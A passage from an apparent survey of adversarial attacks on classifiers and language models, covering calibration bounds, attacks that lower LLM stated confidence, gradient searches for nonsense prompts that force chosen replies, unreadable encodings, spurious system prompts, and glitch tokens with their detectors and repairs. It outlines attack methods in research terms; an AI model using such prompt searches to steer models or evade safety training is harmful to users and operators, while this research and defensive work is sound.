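| Adversarial training | 87% / 79% / 14% | 2.82 / 3.24 / 14.90 |
| Mixture of randomised attacks | 97% / 94% / 70% | 0.22 / 0.43 / 2.88 |

The entropy attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by eight points and raised its log loss slightly. PGD did far more harm. But the network was a weak baseline. Its log loss on unaltered digits was 2.82, worse than the 2.30 it would have scored by giving every digit a probability of 10%. Since its accuracy was 87%, some of its errors must already have been extremely confident. Log loss is also a poor measure of whether the entropy attack worked, because complete success would have lowered it to 2.30.

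The same attack did much more damage when the task was to predict a number, the quality rating of a wine. The adversarially trained network's log loss rose from 1.15 to 20.43, nearly as high as under PGD (22.88). The loss of a network trained against attacks generated by a second neural network rose only from 1.22 to 1.34.

Arce and colleagues also attacked a filter that keeps the half of a test set with the lowest entropy. They raised the entropy of digits, which the filter should keep, and lowered the entropy of clothing pictures, which it should reject. On the images that passed, networks trained on varied attacks were more accurate than methods that try to infer the original input before classifying it.

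### Bounding calibration error under attack

Most guarantees for attacked classifiers cover the label alone. Emde and colleagues extended them to worst-case calibration error in 2023. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a method for medical images that needs no retraining and bounds the error in each confidence bin separately. For any change with a Euclidean length of at most R, the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in a bin should not exceed

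gap on unaltered images + √( ln(2/α) / (2m) ) + L · R

Here m is the number of images in the bin, α is the accepted chance of error (5%), and L is the steepest slope of the confidence at any of those images. The bound covers only images whose confidence is far enough from the bin's edges that the attack should not move them out of it. With a gap of 0.03, 100 images, a slope of 2 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.03 + 0.136 + 0.2, or about 0.37.

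The experiments used R = 0.1, which is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual max-norm budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image. Fillioux and colleagues tested random noise and four gradient-based attacks. When the test images came from the same distribution as the images used to compute the bounds, the bounds held for 90–99% of bins, but they were loose. For two vision transformers and a ResNet18, they differed from the measured error by about 0.3 to 0.6 on average, where the maximum error is 1. A bin with a true error of 0.05 might therefore get a bound of 0.45, which is too high to help a doctor decide whether to trust a confidence of 90%. On three datasets where the two sets of images came from different distributions, the ResNet18's bounds held for only 23% of bins under PGD.

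The bounds are also not strict guarantees. The method measures the slope only at the original image, and a very confident network can be almost flat there but steep nearby. For example, suppose a two-class network has a score of 7, or 99.9% confidence, and an attack can lower that score by 6 within the allowed distance. Estimating from the slope at the original image gives a drop of about half a percentage point, but the confidence can fall to 73%. The formula's square-root term accounts for the limited number of images, but not for an attack that lowers accuracy by changing labels.

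### Confidence that language models state in words

A language model can also write its confidence into its answer, such as "B, 80%". This number is part of the generated text, separate from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested whether small changes to a prompt could lower the stated confidence. They searched for such changes by replacing words with synonyms, adding typos, swapping neighbouring words and removing words. They also added strings of words to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

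The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on medical, general-knowledge and reasoning questions, with four ways of asking for confidence. The table shows the effects of changing the question, averaged over all these combinations. The last two columns show how many of the originally right and originally wrong answers changed.

| Change to the question | Average drop in confidence | Questions with a drop | Average drop on those | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
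|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 5.8 points | 29.3% | 18.5 points | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Synonyms, swaps and removals | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% | 74.0% |

Most questions therefore showed no drop in confidence, but when confidence did drop, it fell enough to affect how far a person would trust the answer. Existing adversarial texts that had not been optimised against confidence lowered it by at most 5%. Asking for a separate confidence score at each reasoning step usually produced lower scores before any attack, and these fell further under attack. In a smaller test with GPT-4o, the mixed word changes lowered confidence by 4.8 points on average and changed 13.3% of the correct answers. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

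These attacks differ from those on image classifiers in two ways. Obadinma and Zhu did not hold the answers fixed, and they tried only to lower confidence, so they did not test whether an attacker could make a model state 99% confidence in a wrong answer. A drop in confidence is also sometimes reasonable, because removing a word can make a question less clear.

The added strings had a larger effect on Llama-3-8B. Optimised strings lowered its stated confidence by 10.3 points on average, while random words lowered it by only 0.3 points. In the worst combination of questions and prompting, optimised strings lowered it by 29.5 points. But random words changed 45.2% of the right answers, compared with 55.9% for optimised strings. Most of the changed answers may therefore reflect the model's general sensitivity to irrelevant text, while the drop in confidence seems to depend on the optimisation.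 Obadinma and Zhu also tried common defences and found most of them ineffective or counterproductive.

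## Nonsense prompts that steer language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Even a string of fragments that people can't read changes the probabilities, so someone can search for a string that makes a chosen sentence the most likely reply.

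A meaningless prompt has no right answer, so such a reply is not wrong in the way that the label "cat" on a picture of a dog is. The model may be making a confident mistake by treating noise as a request for the sentence it outputs. Or the string may contain real clues to that sentence, which the model can use and people overlook.

### How the search works

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, ran the search on LLaMA2-Chat and Vicuna, two families of chat models from 2023. The search minimises the loss of the target text:

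−Σ_i log p(x_i | prompt, x_1, …, x_{i−1})

where x_i is the target's i-th token. If a three-token target has probabilities of 10%, 80% and 90%, the loss is 2.63. Changing the prompt so that the first probability rises to 50% cuts the loss to 1.02.

Unlike a pixel, a token cannot change slightly. The model does, however, represent each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. In outline, the search repeats three steps:

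1. Calculate the loss of the target text under the current prompt.
2. Use the gradients with respect to the token embeddings to suggest replacements at each position.
3. Run the model on a sample of these replacements and keep the best one.

The third step is necessary because gradients are reliable only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large one.

One target was a sentence saying that Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota. The search found a jumble of brackets, code and foreign words that also included "wiki", "hen", "Road in" and "Minnesota". LLaMA2 replied with the exact sentence and went on to describe the street.

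### What makes a target easy or hard

Cherepanova and Zou counted a prompt as successful if the reply contained the exact target text when the model always picked the most probable next token. The table shows success rates for 20-token prompts, with 200 targets of each kind.

| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Sentences from work emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
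| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Other researchers have used similar strings against models' safety training.

Short targets were much easier to elicit. The success rate was 91% on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA2-7B for targets of up to 10 tokens, but below 20% and 10%, respectively, for those over 22 tokens. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate on LLaMA2-7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences.

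Targets also had to be fairly natural. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, and kinds of text with lower average perplexity were easier to produce, but the pattern was not clear for individual texts. For targets made of random tokens, the success rate was below 3%. In an ordinary sentence, the earlier words help the model predict the later ones. Once it has written "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in", it can probably add "Minneapolis" without help from the prompt. Random tokens don't help predict the ones that follow, so the prompt has to determine them all. There are also as many possible 20-token targets as 20-token prompts, so for nearly all targets to be reachable, nearly every prompt would have to lead to a different one.

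Training a model to forget a subject made the search harder but did not stop it. On a version of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books, prompts succeeded for 36% of 60 targets about the books, compared with 66% on the original model.

### Clues or a confident mistake

The prompts do contain clues to their targets. On average, about two of the 20 tokens also appeared in the target, though prompts with more shared tokens were not significantly more successful. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the targets. Some failed prompts still produced text close to the target. In one target, *Moskva* was the second and final album of the Russian pop group Glukoza, but Vicuna attributed it to a Russian post-hardcore band. By contrast, Cherepanova and Zou note that models usually respond to random tokens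 by saying that the question makes no sense.

The prompts were fragile, however. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the successful ones, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Deleting the punctuation broke 97% of the successful LLaMA2 prompts. If the model had inferred the topic from "Road in" and "Minnesota", a missing bracket should not have mattered much. But a prompt would also count as broken if the reply described the same street in slightly different words, so these figures may overstate how much meaning was lost.

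For Wikipedia sentences, the reported losses with nonsense prompts correspond to a typical probability of 55% per token on LLaMA2-7B, so the model was far from certain of the target. Sampling at these probabilities, it would write a 15-token target in full about once in 8,000 attempts. The plain request "Repeat this sentence", followed by the target, did worse, at 15% per token, perhaps because LLaMA2 tends to begin with a polite preface. On Vicuna-7B, the plain request did better than the nonsense, with 91% against 77%.

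Researchers could test whether a prompt contains real clues to its target or only triggers a confident mistake by showing it to people, or to a model that wasn't used in the search, and asking which of several targets it belongs to. If they choose correctly far more often than chance, the prompt contains clues that others can read, but if they do no better than chance, it probably exploits a quirk of one model.

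### A different path through the network

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) studied whether language models process nonsense prompts the same way as ordinary language. It used two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, on fact-completion tasks. In the continent task, [X] stands for a place, such as Lavoisier Island, and [Y] for its continent, in this case Antarctica. On OPT-1.3b, the machine-generated prompt "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]" retrieved continents better than sensible prompts such as "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]".

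The table gives averages over 24 such tasks on OPT-1.3b. The last row replaces embeddings with directly optimised sequences of numbers that don't correspond to real tokens.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Perplexity of the prompt | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 28.8% | 400 | 4.7 |
| Nonsense tokens | 46.1% | 30,300 | 3.9 |
| Optimised embeddings | 58.0% | – | 2.1 |

The comparison favours the machine-generated prompts, because the search tuned them on 1,000 solved examples per task. The search could therefore fit the prompts to the form of the answers and to the most common ones. The continent prompt contains one of the possible answers. When Kervadec and colleagues repeated the search on untrained networks, nonsense tokens had 0% accuracy in nearly all cases, while optimised embeddings could at best produce a task's most common answer. The effect of nonsense tokens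 therefore depends on something the model learned in training, but part of their advantage could come from making common answers more likely.

Kervadec and colleagues describe the machine-generated prompts as better calibrated because the entropy was lower, but they acknowledge that they did not compare confidence with accuracy directly. More than half of the answers were wrong with nonsense tokens, and an average entropy does not show whether the model had low confidence in those answers. Measuring the expected calibration error for each kind of prompt, and the confidence on wrong answers alone, would show whether the nonsense helped the model retrieve facts or only raised its confidence.

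Their evidence for a separate internal path comes from the units that each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in these units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. A linear classifier could distinguish the kinds using the activity in any layer. In the smaller model, the units typical of human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words, while those typical of nonsense tokens responded largely to programming terms and punctuation. In the larger model, the units typical of nonsense tokens also responded to many ordinary words.

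This does not show that the model finds its answers in a different way. An input that looks like code will activate units that respond to code, even if those units contribute little to the answer. The word analysis also rested on only four units typical of nonsense tokens in each model, though looser criteria gave similar results. Kervadec and colleagues selected units with a strong estimated influence on the output, but say they do not know how these units help retrieve the right answer. A more direct test would be to switch these units off and see whether accuracy falls for nonsense prompts but not for human ones.

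### Unreadable strings that keep their meaning

Researchers disagree about whether a model's response to unreadable text is a defect. Cherepanova and Zou treat it as a vulnerability. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, argue that such strings carry meaning many models can use, much as fragile image features can help classify real photographs.

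Unlike the other team, Duan and colleagues looked for strings that encode an ordinary text, not strings that trigger an arbitrary reply. They shuffled the text's words, inserted exclamation marks, and replaced tokens until two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, became as likely as possible to translate the string back into the original. They then gave the strings to other models with questions in plain English. One set of strings came from 100 invented facts about companies and people, which no model could know from training, and the other from 100 easy maths problems. The average in the last row covers the five models that were not used in the search.

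| Model | Facts: original / shuffled / optimised | Maths: original / shuffled / optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99% / 29% / 63% | 58% / 18% / 50% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% / 73% / 93% | 100% / 38% / 75% |
| GPT-4o | 98% / 61% / 88% | 95% / 25% / 53% |
| Average of five models | 98% / 54% / 80% | 88% / 27% / 54% |

This is good evidence that the models were decoding a real signal. They could not have memorised invented facts, and a quirk of Mistral or Vicuna would be unlikely to help GPT-4o. But the signal consists largely of the original words. One problem begins "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms". The optimised string keeps all three numbers and nearly every word, scattered among code and unrelated words. Performance was much worse when Duan and colleagues excluded the original tokens from the search.

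But recognising the words is not enough. The shuffled version contains them all, yet the five models solved only 27% of the maths problems from it, half as many as from the optimised strings. The search must have either added information about how the words fit together or made the noise easier to ignore. When models saw only the 70% of tokens that most influenced the output, accuracy fell to between 12% and 25%. This is weaker evidence, because in the starfish example that version had lost the number 14 and so had no correct solution.

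The question also helps the model answer. A model asked which company launched a new packaging initiative only has to find a company name. In line with this, Duan and colleagues found that the internal representation of an optimised string moved closer to that of the original text as the model read the question. One could test when this leads to confident mistakes by asking questions that the string does not answer and measuring how often the model still answers confidently.

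### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on about 1,000 instructions that they had made unreadable, paired with good answers in ordinary English. An automatic judge compared the replies with those of the same models fine-tuned on readable instructions. The models trained on unreadable instructions won 49.78%, 47.13% and 52.22% of the comparisons, an average of 49.71%, where 50% means equal quality.

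Models learn a lot from the answers alone, which makes this result less surprising. The table shows the models' overall scores on MixEval, a mixture of standard question sets, after training with four kinds of instruction.

| Model | Readable | Unreadable | None | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7% | 54.7% | 51.6% | 49.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5% | 60.5% | 58.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.0% | 74.8% | 63.1% | 62.7% |

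Compared with no instructions, unreadable instructions raised scores by only 2 to 3 points for the smaller models but by almost 12 for the largest. The scores measure what the models learned, not how confident they were.

Training can also make models better at reading such strings. In a separate experiment, training on unreadable maths problems raised average accuracy on new unreadable problems to 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on the readable versions.

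### Irrelevant and gibberish system prompts

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, used readable system prompts that seem to have nothing to do with the task. Their search needs no gradients:

1. A language model writes 24 candidate prompts, and a filter rejects any that contain words related to the task.
2. The target model answers training questions under each prompt.
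3. The language model rewrites the five best prompts into 24 new ones.

After three rounds of rewriting, they chose the prompt that did best on validation questions and tested it on new ones. The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. The first column is the best of seven general prompting methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step. PromptWizard is a program that optimises prompts for the task.

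| Model | Best general method | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The gains may come mostly from shorter answers. The experiments cut off every reply at 256 tokens, which penalises methods that make a model reason at length. Many of the irrelevant prompts include instructions to be brief. One that worked well for Qwen3.5-27B on all seven sets is an instruction to discard all explanation and output only the result. Comparing these prompts with a plain request for a short answer and repeating the tests without the limit would show how much the strange wording contributes.

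Many of the prompts are also more relevant than they look. One describes four resonators, three of them dissonant, and tells the model to give the letter of the stable one, which is a metaphor for a multiple-choice question. Batorski and colleagues found that their prompts were about as dissimilar to the task descriptions as random text, but that comparison could easily miss a metaphor. Another prompt hints at the first answer by saying that only the first breath in a cave leaves a visible cloud. Qwen3.5-27B evidently followed such hints. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, prompts of this kind made it choose option A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a direct order to pick the first answer.

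Other prompts steered models towards wrong answers. On OpenBookQA, a set of simpler science questions with four options each, Qwen3.5-27B was right 96% of the time with a prompt chosen for accuracy, but only 19% with one chosen for errors. A confused model would guess and be right 25% of the time, so Qwen3.5-27B was probably recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

The prompts transferred poorly between tasks. OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% of school maths problems with a prompt found for those problems, but only 14.2% with one found for medical questions. Batorski and colleagues interpret this as evidence of very specific interactions between model, task and prompt. A simpler explanation is that the medical questions are multiple-choice, so the prompt found for them leads the model to answer with a letter when the maths problems need a number.

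To test whether the prompts had to be readable, they also tried ones made mostly of invented strings of letters, digits and symbols. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B was right 55.2% of the time with gibberish and 54.4% with readable irrelevant prompts, compared with a reported 41.1% for the best general method. For OLMo-3-7B, they report 35.6% with gibberish and 25.6% with the best general method, but their main results include a general method that reached 34.4%. The scores appear to come from about 90 questions, so the difference between 35.6% and 34.4% amounts to one question. For Llama-3.2-1B, the best general method reached 40.0%, well above the 29.3% with gibberish.

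Batorski and colleagues conclude that structural constraints alone can change a model's behaviour. But their gibberish prompts contain readable commands, including "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and "One char", as well as the required answer format. These commands alone could explain the result for Qwen3.5-27B. The gibberish prompts made that model choose option A 56.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the direct order. Testing the English commands alone, and then with different gibberish around them, would show whether the unreadable part has any effect.

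## Tokens that language models barely saw in training

A glitch token is a single entry in a language model's vocabulary that the model fails to process normally, usually because the token barely appeared in its training data. One glitch token can disrupt the model's output by itself, whereas each of the nonsense prompts above took a search to build.

### How Rumbelow and Watkins found them

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found these tokens by accident while sorting the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share into groups with similar embeddings. When they looked up the token nearest to the centre of each group, the same odd strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens lay close to the centre of the whole vocabulary and rarely belonged to the groups whose centres they were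 nearest to.

When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins then tried such tokens on davinci-instruct-beta, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, at temperature 0, where a model always outputs its most probable token. The responses included claims that it couldn't hear, insults, spelled-out unrelated words and different glitch tokens. For " guiActiveUn", the model answered "You are a banana" and "You are not a robot" about equally often.

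They then tested the whole vocabulary and found 374 tokens that the models had trouble repeating. They called 241 of these "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website", presumably because it had seen that fragment many times but almost never by itself. They called the other 133 "truly weird", though the boundary between the two groups was not sharp.

A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), tested whether three smaller models could repeat a new string after seeing a few examples of repeated strings. The table shows how often the models succeeded on 85 glitch tokens, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

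| Model | Glitch tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT2-xl | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models could repeat random strings they had probably never seen, because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, breaks such strings into familiar pieces. An unfamiliar string can therefore cause the failure only if it has a token of its own.

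### How a token misses its training

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, and they may use different text for each. A glitch token can then arise in four steps:

1. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new vocabulary entry. A string that occurs often enough becomes a single token.
2. The developers train the model on other text, from which they may have filtered out the pages where the string was common. The tokenizer still turns the string into its single token whenever someone types it.
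3. The model looks up an embedding for each token it receives. Prediction errors can adjust an input embedding only when its token occurs in the training text, so the embedding of a missing token stays close to its random starting value.
4. The later layers learn to process the embeddings of tokens that did occur. They have had no practice with this one, and their response depends on which trained embeddings it happens to resemble.

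A string can be common in one body of text and rare in another, as with the token " davidjl". Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, suggests that it comes from the Reddit user davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. Other glitch tokens look like code from online shops or logs from computer games. Rumbelow and Watkins offered this mismatch only as a possible, partial explanation, but Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, also trace glitch tokens to the disconnect between creating the tokenizer and training the model.

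A missing token also gets poor training on the output side. The model calculates each token's logit by multiplying its final internal vector h by that token's row in an output matrix. For row k, the gradient of the loss is

(p_k − y_k) · h

where p_k is the token's predicted probability and y_k is 1 if it is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. A token that never occurs always has y_k = 0, so training only ever pushes its row away from h. Each push is weak. At the start of training, when all 50,257 tokens are about equally likely, the pull on the correct token's row is about 50,000 times as strong. All missing tokens receive much the same pushes, so their rows tend to become similar. Repeating a glitch token is therefore doubly difficult, because the model has to read a poorly trained embedding and then select a poorly trained row.

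Some models use the same matrix for input and output, so these pushes affect the embeddings too. Glitch tokens end up at very different distances from the centre of the vocabulary. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.06 from the centre, compared with an average of 1.00 for all tokens. In GPT2-xl, glitch tokens tended to be as far from the centre as possible. For example, "rawdownload" was at 3.34, compared with an average of 1.84. In GPT2-small, many glitch tokens lay near the centre, but "inventoryQuantity" and "soDeliveryDate" were among the tokens farthest from it.

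Some glitch tokens also received more training than others. A reader of the follow-up post asked text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, for words associated with each token. For " gmaxwell", the username of someone involved with Bitcoin, the model gave words about cryptocurrency, so it must have learned something about that token in training. For " attRot", a variable name from a space-flight game, it gave words about mythology. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", it gave "disperse", "allocate", "circulate" and similar words. This is consistent with a suggestion in *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023) that an untrained embedding may lie close to a real concept by chance. The model would then process " SolidGoldMagikarp" as if it were a word for distributing things.

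### What the detectors inspect

Asking a model to repeat each token is the most direct test, but it takes at least one run per token, and recent vocabularies have well over 100,000 tokens. Detection methods therefore first select the tokens most likely to have been rare in training.

Land and Bartolo's method, usually called Magikarp, searches a model's weights for signs that a token was poorly trained, such as an embedding of unusual length or an unusual row in the output matrix, and then tests the candidates with prompts. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, May 2026) also inspects the output matrix. It uses singular value decomposition to find the matrix's main directions and lists the tokens that score highest on each. A score based on this analysis, which doesn't require running the model, picked out a Chinese token in GPT-OSS-120B that users had already reported as a glitch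 token. This one case doesn't show how many other glitch tokens the score would miss or how many normal tokens it would flag.

GlitchHunter, another detector from 2024, builds on the observation that glitch tokens often have similar embeddings. It links similar tokens in a graph, divides the graph into clusters and tests which clusters contain glitch tokens. GlitchProber instead runs the model, records its internal activations and trains a classifier on them to separate glitch tokens from normal ones. It therefore needs a labelled sample of both first.

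Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that make the model's next prediction uncertain. Their template asks the model to repeat a string in double angle quotation marks. It also supplies the beginning of the reply, "Sure, the string is:", with the opening quotation marks, so the next token should be the one under test. For each token t, they calculate the entropy of the model's prediction at that point:

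H(t) = −Σ_v P(v | t) log P(v | t)

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. The search for high-entropy tokens starts from one token, t₀, and repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the entropy of t₀ and its gradient with respect to the token's embedding.
2. Take the 32 untested tokens with the embeddings closest to that of t₀, and estimate the entropy of each.
3. Run the model on the eight with the highest estimates, and record which ones it fails to repeat.
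4. Make the one with the highest measured entropy the new t₀.

The estimate in step 2 is

H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (e_t − e_t₀)

where e_t is the embedding of t. With embeddings of only two numbers, suppose H(t₀) is 2.0 and the gradient is (3, −1). A neighbour whose embedding differs by (0.2, −0.1) has an estimated entropy of 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.1, or 2.7. The estimate is accurate only for small differences, a problem that the gradient search for nonsense prompts shares. Wu and colleagues found that the detector did worse when the search was not confined to nearby tokens.

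A token counts as a glitch token only if the model also fails to repeat it with two other templates, a check meant to reduce false alarms. The table shows how many true glitch tokens each method found among its first 1,000 candidates.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Magikarp | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 664 | 568 |
| Llama-2-7B | 61 | 100 | 319 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
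| Gemma-2-9B | 29 | 623 | 775 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 110 | 219 |
| Average of ten models | 40.9 | 553.9 | 612.0 |

GlitchMiner's average of 612 is about 10% higher than Magikarp's, but the difference varies a lot between models. GlitchMiner found three times as many glitch tokens as Magikarp in Llama-2-7B and fewer in Llama-3.1-8B. The two Qwen models had so many glitch tokens that both methods were right nearly every time. GlitchMiner started its search from the token with the shortest embedding, and embedding length is one of the signs Magikarp uses. Random starting points gave similar results for most models.

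### Uncertain failures and confident ones

Searching for high entropy can find glitch tokens, which suggests that models are uncertain in many of these failures. Wu and colleagues also report that glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal tokens in all ten models.

However, these figures do not show how common confident failures are. A glitch token that produces a confident wrong answer has low entropy, so the search tends to reach it late, and an average can hide a minority of such tokens. High entropy is also an unreliable sign of failure. In Mistral-7B, 781 of GlitchMiner's first 1,000 candidates were not glitch tokens.

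At temperature 0, davinci-instruct-beta should have given the same reply every time, but Rumbelow and Watkins found that its replies to many glitch tokens changed from one run to the next. They guess that several replies had nearly equal probabilities, so tiny rounding errors decided between them. Consistent with this, *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that the model's most likely first token in response to " SolidGoldMagikarp" had a probability of only 22.75%.

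ChatGPT, by contrast, repeated a few tokens as the same wrong word over many attempts: " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182", " guiActiveUn" as "reception" and " Smartstocks" as "Followers". A couple of weeks later, it repeated " Smartstocks" as "406" instead. ChatGPT stalled on most of the weird tokens. The model davinci-instruct-beta gave "Deity" for " Dragonbound" under all twelve wordings of the request. A steady answer at temperature 0 does not imply high confidence, though, because a model at that setting always gives its top answer, even one with a probability of 20%. ChatGPT was probably choosing its words partly at random, which would make its steady answers better evidence of confidence.

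*Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* compares probabilities for " SolidGoldMagikarp" in code-davinci-002, a base model trained only to predict text, and in two models that OpenAI fine-tuned from it. The prompt asked for the string and ended with the start of a reply, "The word is" followed by an opening quotation mark. The table shows the probabilities of two wrong continuations, "dis" for "disperse" and "dist" for "distribute".

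| Model | "dis" | "dist" |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (base) | 32.04% | 32.74% |
| text-davinci-002 (fine-tuned) | 99.99% | Under 0.001% |
| text-davinci-003 (fine-tuned) | 0.15% | 99.84% |

The base model split its probability mainly between two words, and each fine-tuned model put almost all of it on one of them. The extreme confidence seems to come from fine-tuning, not from the glitch token alone. According to the post, text-davinci-002 often gives extremely low probabilities to everything except its top choice. But fine-tuning did not have this effect on every model. Under slightly different prompts, the top wrong token had a probability of 67.23% in text-davinci-001 and 11.91% in text-curie-001.

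An entropy search could also miss confident mistakes. The figures in the table put the entropy at no less than about 1.1 for the base model and no more than about 0.002 for text-davinci-002. The same token would therefore rank far lower in a search of the fine-tuned model, even though that model's mistake is more confident. Even the base model was less uncertain than its entropy suggests, since "disperse" and "distribute" mean nearly the same thing and together had a probability of about 65%.

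Testing every token in a vocabulary and recording the model's confidence in each wrong reply would show how common each kind of failure is. Detectors that rank tokens by their weights do not select for uncertainty, so they could provide a less biased sample than GlitchMiner does.

### Repairing tokens without changing the model

If the fault lies in one token's embedding, a model should do better when it receives the same text as several well-trained tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GlitchPatch*. In one example, a model received the name "fortawesome", which its tokenizer turns into a single glitch token, and described a game about building forts. When the name was written as "fort awesome", which becomes two normal tokens, the model correctly described a library of icons.

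They first tried deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens, so that the tokenizer would leave the smaller pieces separate. In Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones. Normal tokens are far more numerous, so the share of faulty tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. The normal tokens that broke were longer ones that depended on the deleted rules. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, deleting the rule for the glitch token "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from forming the normal token "Infrastructure".

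GlitchPatch leaves the rules alone and replaces a glitch token only where it appears in the final sequence. It prepares the replacements in advance:

1. List the sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same text.
2. Rank them with a quick estimate of how often their parts cause errors, and keep the best eight.
3. Test these with prompts that ask the model to repeat the string, spell it and count its characters.
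4. Check the best sequence with four new prompts, and keep the original token if any of them fails.

The score in the third step is

(N_fix / m) − 2 · (N_reg / m₊) − 0.02 · (Δ / 8)

where m is the number of test prompts, 12 by default, and m₊ is how many of them the model passes with the original token. N_fix counts failures that the replacement corrects, N_reg counts new failures, and Δ is the number of added tokens. Suppose the model passes six of the 12 prompts with the original token. A replacement that corrects five failures, causes one new one and adds two tokens scores 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.005, or about 0.08. That is just above the minimum of 0.05.

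On ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens. The best competing method, which adds a small trained component to the model, repaired 70.73%. GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because, by design, it never replaces them. The repairs also carried over to other tasks, raising average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8% on questions, copying tasks and code that contained glitch tokens. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the repairs reduced the share of unsafe responses from 23.4% to 6.1%.

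These results support the explanation that the fault is in the token, because only the split into tokens changes while the weights and the text stay the same. But splitting each glitch token into the two pieces that had formed it repaired only 38–44% of them on the three models tested. The rest of GlitchPatch's success depended on finding a suitable split for each token. Some failures may also be unrelated to undertrained embeddings, since a model can read a word correctly and still miscount its letters.

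### Which current models still have them

Tang and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open-weight models, several released in 2026. They called a token a glitch token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Glitch tokens | Share of vocabulary | Share after GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22,026 | 17.17% | 2.58% |
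| Gemma-4-31B | 36,045 | 13.75% | 1.51% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29,451 | 11.86% | 1.48% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20,444 | 13.20% | 2.25% |

These numbers are much larger than the 133 "truly weird" tokens of 2023, mainly because the definition is broader. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the tokens failed only the counting test. Even without those, Qwen3.8-27B has more than 20,000 tokens that it cannot repeat or cannot spell. But misspelling "rastructure" is a much milder fault than responding with an insult when asked to repeat a string. The counts are good evidence that token-level failures remain common in current open-weight models, but they do not show that tens of thousands of tokens per model are as poorly trained as " SolidGoldMagikarp".

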